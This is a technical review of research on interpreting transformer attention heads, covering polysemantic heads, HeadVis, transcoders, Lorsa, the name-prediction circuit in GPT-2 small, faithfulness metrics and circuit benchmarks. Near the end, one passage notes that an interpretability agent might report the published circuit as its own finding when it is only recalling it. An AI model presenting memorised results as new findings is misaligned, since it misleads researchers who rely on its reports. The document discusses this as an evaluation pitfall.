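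Interventions can also be hard to interpret because other heads can compensate. Kamath and colleagues think this is why they had to change so many heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment. When some heads stopped attending to "Sally", heads in later layers seemed to start attending to it. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits for the same effect. An experiment on one head could therefore find almost no change even if that head normally contributes a lot to the output.

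A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could draw on several heads' attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, it usually took two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* likewise describes parts of the weights that work across several heads. The QK attribution for one head could therefore be accurate but explain only part of why information moved.

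## Does a head do one thing on all text?

Names such as "concordance head" are based on a handful of prompts. To see what heads do more generally, Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool that shows a head's behaviour across a large dataset, much as lists of top-activating text do for a neuron. Heads are harder to display than neurons because each attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, and a head's output is a vector rather than a single number.

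A HeadVis user usually starts with a scatter plot of all the heads in a model and picks one that is extreme on some measure, such as the induction score. This score is the head's average attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. HeadVis then shows passages from the dataset, grouped by their highest attention weight. It colours each token by the largest attention weight from that token to any position, and hovering over the token shows where its attention goes. For any pair of tokens, HeadVis can also list the feature pairs that contribute to the attention score (the QK attribution) and the features that the head reads and writes (the OV attribution).

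Luger and colleagues used HeadVis on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Rhymes, years and line breaks

One of Haiku's induction heads also matches sounds. In a poem, it attended strongly from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Exact induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The QK attribution paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV attribution looked like ordinary induction, since the head read a line break and promoted another. Other heads matched words across languages or the first items of two lists. The induction score misses all of these matches because it counts only repeated tokens.

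Earlier research had found that a second head helps measure the width of a line by counting the characters since the last line break. In the wider dataset, this head had three behaviours, which together covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at.

| Text | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Years, such as 1776 | "776" | "1" |
| Long words, such as "interpretability" | "ability" | "interpret" |
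| Line breaks | A line break | An earlier line break |

When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The QK attributions for years had suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because they paired the "1" with the three digits after it and the tokenizer splits all these years in the same way. The attributions did not show the limit at 1986 because each one explains a single score on a single text.

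### What clusters can and can't establish

The three behaviours look different to a reader, but the head might process them in the same way. As a quick check, HeadVis collects the query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest head outputs, then plots each set of vectors using PCA. For the line-width head, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, based on these clusters and the readable attention patterns.

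Clusters alone would be weaker evidence, because the directions in which keys vary most may barely affect the attention scores. PCA can also miss a real difference if two behaviours differ only in directions that the plot leaves out. A single cloud of points therefore doesn't show that a head does only one thing. The plots include only the pairs with the largest outputs, so they can also miss a weak behaviour.

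A more direct test would be to find weights for three separate heads that each do one of these jobs and together reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues would like to see this done but haven't done it.

### One broad job or many narrow ones?

The head that selected option B in Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice example does much more than answer such questions. None of its top examples in the dataset were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. The PCA plots showed one continuous cloud, so Luger and colleagues used QK attributions. Across several kinds of text, including a dialogue and a sentiment-classification task, the head matched features marking content as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce it, then copied that content.

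The features were completely different in each kind of text, so the head could still have many separate behaviours that look alike. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave similar keys. The features with the closest keys also marked relevant content, although they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. A matrix can give perpendicular features the same key. For example, W_K = [1, 1] turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 1. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

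Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They studied only a few examples and didn't have a description precise enough to test on the rest of the dataset. A description like "attends to relevant content" is so broad that it would be hard to find a counterexample.

### A clear rule that is hard to see in ordinary text

A fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. In one passage it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This led Luger and colleagues to suspect that the head doesn't attend between things that belong together. They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than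 to any of the other four. If the head had no preference, we would expect about 20%.

The queries and keys explain this result. With the averages subtracted, a country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) and was almost perpendicular to the keys of other cities (0.01). In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were slightly similar (0.17), so the head's query and key weights reverse the relationship.

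On ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region with no odd one out. In one text, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and the QK attribution showed a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had put it there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. As with induction heads, the attention map alone doesn't show this.

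Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the rule. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below that for Ivory Coast. Something else must therefore also affect this head's attention. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places.

### How common are heads with several jobs?

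*Successor Heads* (2023) described a polysemantic head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". On text where this head was particularly important to the model's prediction, it mostly did this, but it also promoted acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured larger numbers.

Kissane et al. estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several jobs, because they found only 14 candidates for heads with a single job. He et al. cite this line of work as having failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads, which is a different claim. The estimate may be too high, because Kissane et al. looked at a small sample of SAE features for each head and acknowledge that they could have missed patterns at other levels of abstraction. Someone who listed the answer-selection head's features in the same way might have counted multiple-choice questions, sentiment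 and dialogue as unrelated jobs.

For one head in layer 10, Kissane and colleagues checked the result without SAEs. They wrote synthetic texts for two of the head's apparent tasks and removed each head in the layer in turn. On both tasks, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other. The head is clearly involved in both tasks, though a single, more general mechanism could also explain both results.

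These cases limit what we can conclude from a head's name. If we removed the line-width head to study line breaks, the model might also get worse at handling years and split words. We would then learn little about line breaks from a rise in its loss on ordinary text. The rule about foreign cities predicts the fourth head's attention very well on sentences designed to test it, but poorly on much of the text the model normally processes.

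A head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron can write in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons. A head can write in many directions, so it could put information about years in one and information about line breaks in another, and later layers could distinguish them without using other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether the line-width head works this way.

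### When several heads share a job

One job may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues studied this with multitoken transcoders, which approximate an attention layer using features that can each draw on several heads.

1. At each position j, an encoder like an SAE's computes an activation a_fj for every feature f.
2. Each feature has a learned weight m_fh for every head h in the original layer. These weights combine the heads' attention patterns into one for the feature, P^f_ij = Σ_h m_fh A^h_ij. An extra weight lets the feature keep information in place.
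3. The feature's activation at position i is Σ_j P^f_ij a_fj, and a decoder writes this multiple of the feature's output vector.

Suppose one head divides its attention equally between tokens 1 and 2, and another divides its attention equally between tokens 2 and 3. A feature with weights of 1 and −1 on these heads has the pattern (0.5, 0, −0.5). The pattern is zero at token 2, which both heads attend to, so neither head's attention map would show what the feature does.

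Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many of the features were interpretable, including one that attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features that used similar combinations of heads often had related functions, such as predicting delimiters or doing induction in code. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction, so the usual label for those heads seems at least partly right.

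Their main evidence for superposition is that the transcoder needs many more active features when each can use only one head. These one-head features also attended between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. But several heads might share the work of moving one kind of information, and a one-head version would then need a separate feature for each head. That would explain the extra features even if the layer didn't have more jobs than heads.

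A job may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, first separately and then together. The joint SAE needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. However, they chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there, so the two layers may have more in common than most.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to train a wide replacement layer with many simple heads that computed their own attention patterns. A few of these heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't solve the problems they had training the layer.

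### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Lorsa, the replacement layer that He and colleagues designed, also learns its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads one direction, w_v, and writes one direction, w_o. Its activation at position i is

z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j),

and it writes z_i w_o. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Because z_i is a sum over earlier tokens, a picture of its terms shows how much each token contributed, which the attention weights alone don't.

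| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

Many Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights, as the third row of the table shows. He et al. acknowledge that such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a sparsity limit on its output. They would have preferred simpler queries and keys, but accuracy fell sharply when these had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Lorsa therefore simplifies the outputs of attention much more than its patterns.

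Lorsa reproduces the original layer's output reasonably well. In one comparison, it left 11.3% of the output's variance unexplained when trained from random weights, and 12.4% when He and colleagues fixed the query and key weights to those of the original heads. Learning new attention patterns therefore helped only a little. Lorsa's error was generally higher than that of SAEs trained on the same layers, though SAEs have the easier task of reproducing their own input.

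Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, and SAEs trained on attention outputs have the same problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes the problem to these outputs occupying relatively few dimensions, and proposes initializing each Lorsa head within the directions that an original head uses.

He et al. used GPT-4o to describe Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M and test the descriptions. Lorsa scored higher than SAEs in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. They also found narrower versions of familiar heads, including one that does induction only for the word "you". Luger et al. see this narrowness as a drawback, because the ability to copy any token may be easier to understand as a single behaviour. Lorsa has to split a head with that ability into many one-direction heads, so the number of Lorsa heads does not measure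 how many jobs a layer does.

### Is this superposition?

He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head. In the main text, they report that about 25% of Lorsa heads draw on several original heads, but in an appendix they put the share at about half. In the appendix, they count how many original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of a Lorsa head's output, so a Lorsa head that gets 88% of its output from one original head still counts as drawing on several.

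Jermyn and colleagues consider their results significant evidence of superposition across heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. This may be partly because Luger and colleagues use a stricter standard. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The "you" head doesn't meet this standard because, although it draws almost equally on two original heads, both already do induction on their own.

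Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for layers where the computations outnumber the heads that share them. Their previous-token mechanism is clearly spread over several heads, but superposition may not be the reason. The heads read from largely different parts of the residual stream, so using several may let the layer carry more information than one head could. The layer's main previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Some of the rest goes to punctuation and line breaks, through a second mechanism that almost every head in the layer seems to share.

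### Labels for the smaller units

Splitting heads into smaller units doesn't remove the problem with labels. In Llama-3.1-8B, six Lorsa heads bring the two numbers in "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. But such heads can respond to different things when the operation changes.

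| Operation | Head 3646 | Head 3648 | Head 2668 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Second number ends in 2 | Second number ends in 4 | No clear role |
| Subtraction | Smaller number ends in 2 | Smaller number ends in 4 | No clear role |
| Multiplication | Second number is 2 or 12 | Second number is 4, 24 or 40 | Second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60 |
| Division | Second number is 2 | Second number is 4 | Second number is around 3 or 30 |

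Someone who tested head 2668 only on addition would conclude that it has nothing to do with arithmetic. Ordinary text could be misleading too, since one of the top examples for head 3648 is about a football team's 4-4-2 formation.

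## When does a picture support a claim about mechanism?

The randomised-weights test can rule out pictures that don't depend on what a network learned, but a picture can pass it and still suggest the wrong mechanism. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest theoretical case for this worry. Its "myopic" methods are those that examine one attention pattern or weight matrix in isolation.

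### Matching brackets without a stack

Wen and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of brackets that have to close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. The textbook solution uses a stack, where each opening bracket goes on top of a pile and is removed when its partner arrives. The bracket on top determines which closing bracket may come next. A transformer could imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported heads that do.

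The models had two layers with one head each. All of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random starting weights. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between the patterns of two models was 2.2 to 2.3, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns.

A theorem explains why so many patterns work. Suppose the first layer's output e for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. A matched pair has no effect on what may come next, so its two contributions to the second layer's output should cancel. The value vectors are the same whichever position attends to them, so they can cancel every time only if the ratio between the pair's attention weights is fixed. In terms of scores, this means

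(e_c − e_c′)ᵀ W_QK (e_open − e_close) = 0

for every matching pair and any two closing brackets c and c′ at the attending position. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner's value has to be −2 times the opening bracket's.

Under some technical conditions, a model that predicts optimally on sequences of any length must satisfy this equation. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including one that gives every earlier token the same weight. After "([]", the contributions of "[" and "]" cancel, so the MLP receives only the contribution of "(". Models with attention fixed to be uniform reached over 99% accuracy. Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention weights in LSTMs therefore apply to transformers too, at least on this task.

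A clear attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the model's task. Wen and colleagues trained other transformers to copy their input, and some heads attended mostly to closing brackets. This pattern doesn't help with copying, which the model can do without attention because the residual stream at each position already contains the token to copy.

Another theorem concerns pruning a large transformer with random weights by setting some of them to zero. If the transformer is wide enough and has four times as many layers as a target transformer, some pruned version will very probably approximate the target. It follows that for any single matrix in the large network, there are two pruned versions that share that matrix but compute different functions, because the matrix can sit in one of the construction's spare layers, which only pass their input along.

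The proof assumes that the target's weight matrices aren't too large and adds an adjustable bypass around layer normalisation. It shows that misleading matrices can exist, but doesn't show that training usually produces them. It also doesn't cover methods that follow information through several matrices, and Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on whole circuits. Their own equation combines W_QK with the first layer's outputs, and models that came closer to satisfying it tended to do better on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length.

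### A circuit for finding the right name

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that are responsible for some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit GPT-2 small uses for a name-prediction task that many later studies reuse. If a text mentions Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

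Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. This method replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes to a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) clearly reduced the model's preference for the right name. The heads' attention patterns suggested why. On average, 0.59 of their attention from the last position went to "Mary".

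The attention patterns don't show whether the heads copy the name. To test this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's W_OV, applied the final normalisation and W_U, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for these three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers. Two other heads also attended to names but lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to. Someone looking only at an attention map could easily have given both kinds of head the same label.

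The copying test shows what a head writes if it attends to a name, but not why the name movers attend to Mary rather than John. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace this difference to four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John".

These four inhibition heads rely on earlier heads that detect the repeated "John", including two induction heads. Here the induction heads mainly pass on the *position* of the first "John" instead of predicting what followed it. Changing the position information in the detecting heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of patching the inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8%. Someone who relied on the usual description of an induction head would misunderstand its role in this circuit.

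Wang and colleagues then removed all three name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated for the loss, and the researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They might have concluded from the removal alone that the name movers barely matter.

### Scoring the whole circuit

The final circuit has 26 heads. To score it, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, using averages from sentences with three different names. In the table, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads removed from both.

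| Criterion | What should hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | A gap of 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | F(C without K) is close to F(M without K) for every K in the circuit | Small gaps for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a targeted search |
| Minimality | Each head makes a difference after the removal of some other set of heads | At least 1% of 3.56 for every head |

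Completeness matters because models can have redundant components. Suppose two heads can each do a task alone, and the logit difference is 3 with either or both. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit's logit difference drops to 0 while the model's stays at 3, because the circuit leaves out the other head.

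The name circuit fails by this standard, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because 3.09 is most of the original logit difference. They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the final circuit, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was a less complete explanation.

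If the circuit is right that the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name too should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With another mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general idea, though Wang and colleagues note that people could have found such examples without the circuit.

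The account is still incomplete. The scores are measured with every MLP layer intact, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

### What does 87% faithfulness mean?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the 87% depends heavily on how one measures it. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did replacing activations with ones from another prompt rather than with an average.

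A circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives 3.3/4.1, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores than the alternative. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit can behave quite differently from the model on many prompts even when the average is good.

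Often no single choice of ablation is correct, because the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with their averages over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes this information, so a faithful circuit must include the parts that work out that the next word is a name. Miller and colleagues also tested three automatic discovery methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. The methods seemed to make mistakes when the "true" circuit was defined using a different kind of ablation from theirs, but they recovered it perfectly when the ablations matched.

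A circuit's size depends on how faithful it is required to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on the name task, 4,000 for 90% and 16,000 for 95%. A model trained to resist adversarial inputs needed 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 at the same thresholds, so its circuit counts as simpler only at 90% and 95%.

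There may be more than one circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) formally defines the case in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of discovery method and metric find different parts of the published name circuit, and that none recovers all of it.

Testing a circuit's parts one at a time can also make the circuit look as small as possible when it isn't. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a three-part circuit that stops being faithful if any one part is removed, but is faithful if two particular parts are removed together, leaving only the third.

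### Circuit benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make such scores comparable by fixing the tasks, models and altered prompts. They define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the logits of the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They then calculate f for circuits C_k that contain a share k of the model's connections, and combine the results into two scores:

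CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do on the task, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's. If every circuit matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported circuit submissions from three teams. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the highest CPR was 2.43, so the circuits' logit difference averaged more than twice the model's. Such circuits may help identify parts that support the right answer, but they don't reproduce what the model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found a similar problem with a method whose high CPR came mostly from overshooting.

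The best CMD on this task was 0.02, which leaves little room for improvement. There is more room on harder tasks, such as difficult school science questions, where the best CMD in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18.

A low distance still doesn't show that a method found the right connections, so the benchmark includes a model trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. The recovery score measures how well a method ranks that circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect. The table compares the two kinds of result for edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection.

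| Method | Distance from GPT-2 small | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Using altered prompts made the circuits match GPT-2 far better but slightly worsened recovery of the known circuit. The two scores come from different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that we shouldn't use one as a substitute for the other.

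More recent results support this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs of circuits of the same size in which the more faithful one did worse on new inputs. In one setting, choosing the more faithful circuit from such pairs lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that 17 of 59 circuits found by attribution patching scored below 0.3 on the kind of data used to find them, and four did no better than a fully ablated model.

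The name task is also becoming less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can describe the published circuit when asked, so an agent that reports the circuit as a finding may only be remembering it.

### The right output by a different mechanism

A circuit keeps parts of the original model, but some methods replace some of them with newly trained components. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, for example, come from a model in which transcoders replace the MLP layers. A transcoder could produce the same output as the layer it replaces by a different mechanism.

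In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to reproduce a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i). When trained on random inputs, the transcoder learned the same two features for each input. When one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original layer, that detects p and outputs p. Training favours having few active features, and this feature replaces three ordinary ones when the input is p.

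The two mechanisms agree on p but can differ nearby. Suppose the special feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature is active. On p, the activation is 1 and the first three outputs are 1, 1, 1, which matches the original layer. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the original layer gives 0.5, 1, 1, but the special feature gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. A graph based on the transcoder would wrongly show that the second output depends on the first input.

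Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, which measures how each output responds to small changes in each input. In the toy model, this removed the special feature but slightly distorted some of the others. In real models, superposition probably blurs the Jacobian, so Olah doesn't think an exact match is desirable. He describes all of the note's results as preliminary.

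Replacing one layer at a time limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, because the transcoder has to produce the right vector after every layer. Still, researchers need interventions such as those on Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the graph against the original model.

### Contribution and causal effect

We can reasonably judge whether a part matters by its contribution, which is how much it added to the output in the actual run, or by its causal effect, which is how much the output would change if we altered the part. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit on every prompt, its contribution is 2, but mean ablation has no effect because it replaces the head's output with the same value.

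Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, compare the two using UNPACK, which measures contributions. It holds the attention weights and MLP activations fixed and divides the credit for a logit among the parts that produced it. It then divides each part's credit among that part's inputs, and repeats this until it reaches the input tokens. It needs only one run of the model and no interventions.

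On the name task, UNPACK recovered three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by patching. When it traced the name movers' queries, an inhibition head appeared in every case and usually ranked first, but when it traced their keys, inhibition heads appeared in only 48% of cases and ranked around tenth. This matches the finding that inhibition heads act on the queries.

But UNPACK also gave a lot of credit to parts of layer 0 outside the connections in question. To find out why, Chen and colleagues ran it on matching sentences in which no name repeats. The heads in the known circuit appeared in the traces much less often, with drops of 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6. The layer-0 parts appeared about as often as before, so they seem to act like a constant that the model adds whatever the task. This check requires a suitable pair of prompts, which Chen and colleagues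 didn't have for another task they studied, predicting a later year.

The two measures can also differ for the opposite reason. Some backup name movers do little of the name-moving in a normal run, so a map of contributions could easily omit them, but the model's output depends on them once the main name movers are removed.

Contributions are still a useful guide to which parts to test. UNPACK's scores for how strongly parts feed later layers had within-layer rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting those connections, in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

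### A transformer small enough to draw completely

A drawing can show nearly the whole mechanism of a very small transformer. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained one with one layer, one head and two-dimensional embeddings, queries, keys and values, so they could plot each vector exactly. The vocabulary consists of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and after each plus sign the model has to produce the most recent even number. After 10 to 15 minutes of training on a laptop, it almost always did.

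The model takes at most eight tokens at a time, so there are 12 × 8 = 96 possible combinations of token and position. The plots show all of them.

1. The embeddings of even numbers, odd numbers and plus signs lie in separate areas. Position shifts each embedding slightly, so later tokens sit higher.
2. The queries of plus signs have larger dot products with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd numbers. Among even numbers, later positions score higher.
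3. The head therefore copies mainly the value of the most recent even number.
4. Adding this value to the embedding of the plus sign moves it into a region of the plane where the output is that number.

For the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the last plus sign attends mostly to the 6, and the value it receives moves it into the region for 6.

The earlier problems are mostly absent here. The 96 points determine the attention weights and values for all of the about 430 million possible eight-token sequences, and a map of the plane then gives the output for every point the head could produce. A reader could use the plots alone to work out the effect of changing a token or a value, whereas an ordinary attention map covers one text and leaves out the values. The main gap is that the map shows which output the MLP leads to at each point, but not how its 32 neurons compute it.

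Mahajne and Moldwin analysed only one trained model, so another starting point might lead to a different arrangement, as it did with the bracket models' attention patterns. They also point out that two dimensions are too few for more complicated rules, let alone for language.

A second layer's input vectors would depend on the whole preceding sequence, so 96 points would no longer cover every case. Any flat picture of GPT-2 small also has to leave out most of the residual stream's 768 dimensions and nearly all possible texts, and it can't show whether the missing parts affect the output.
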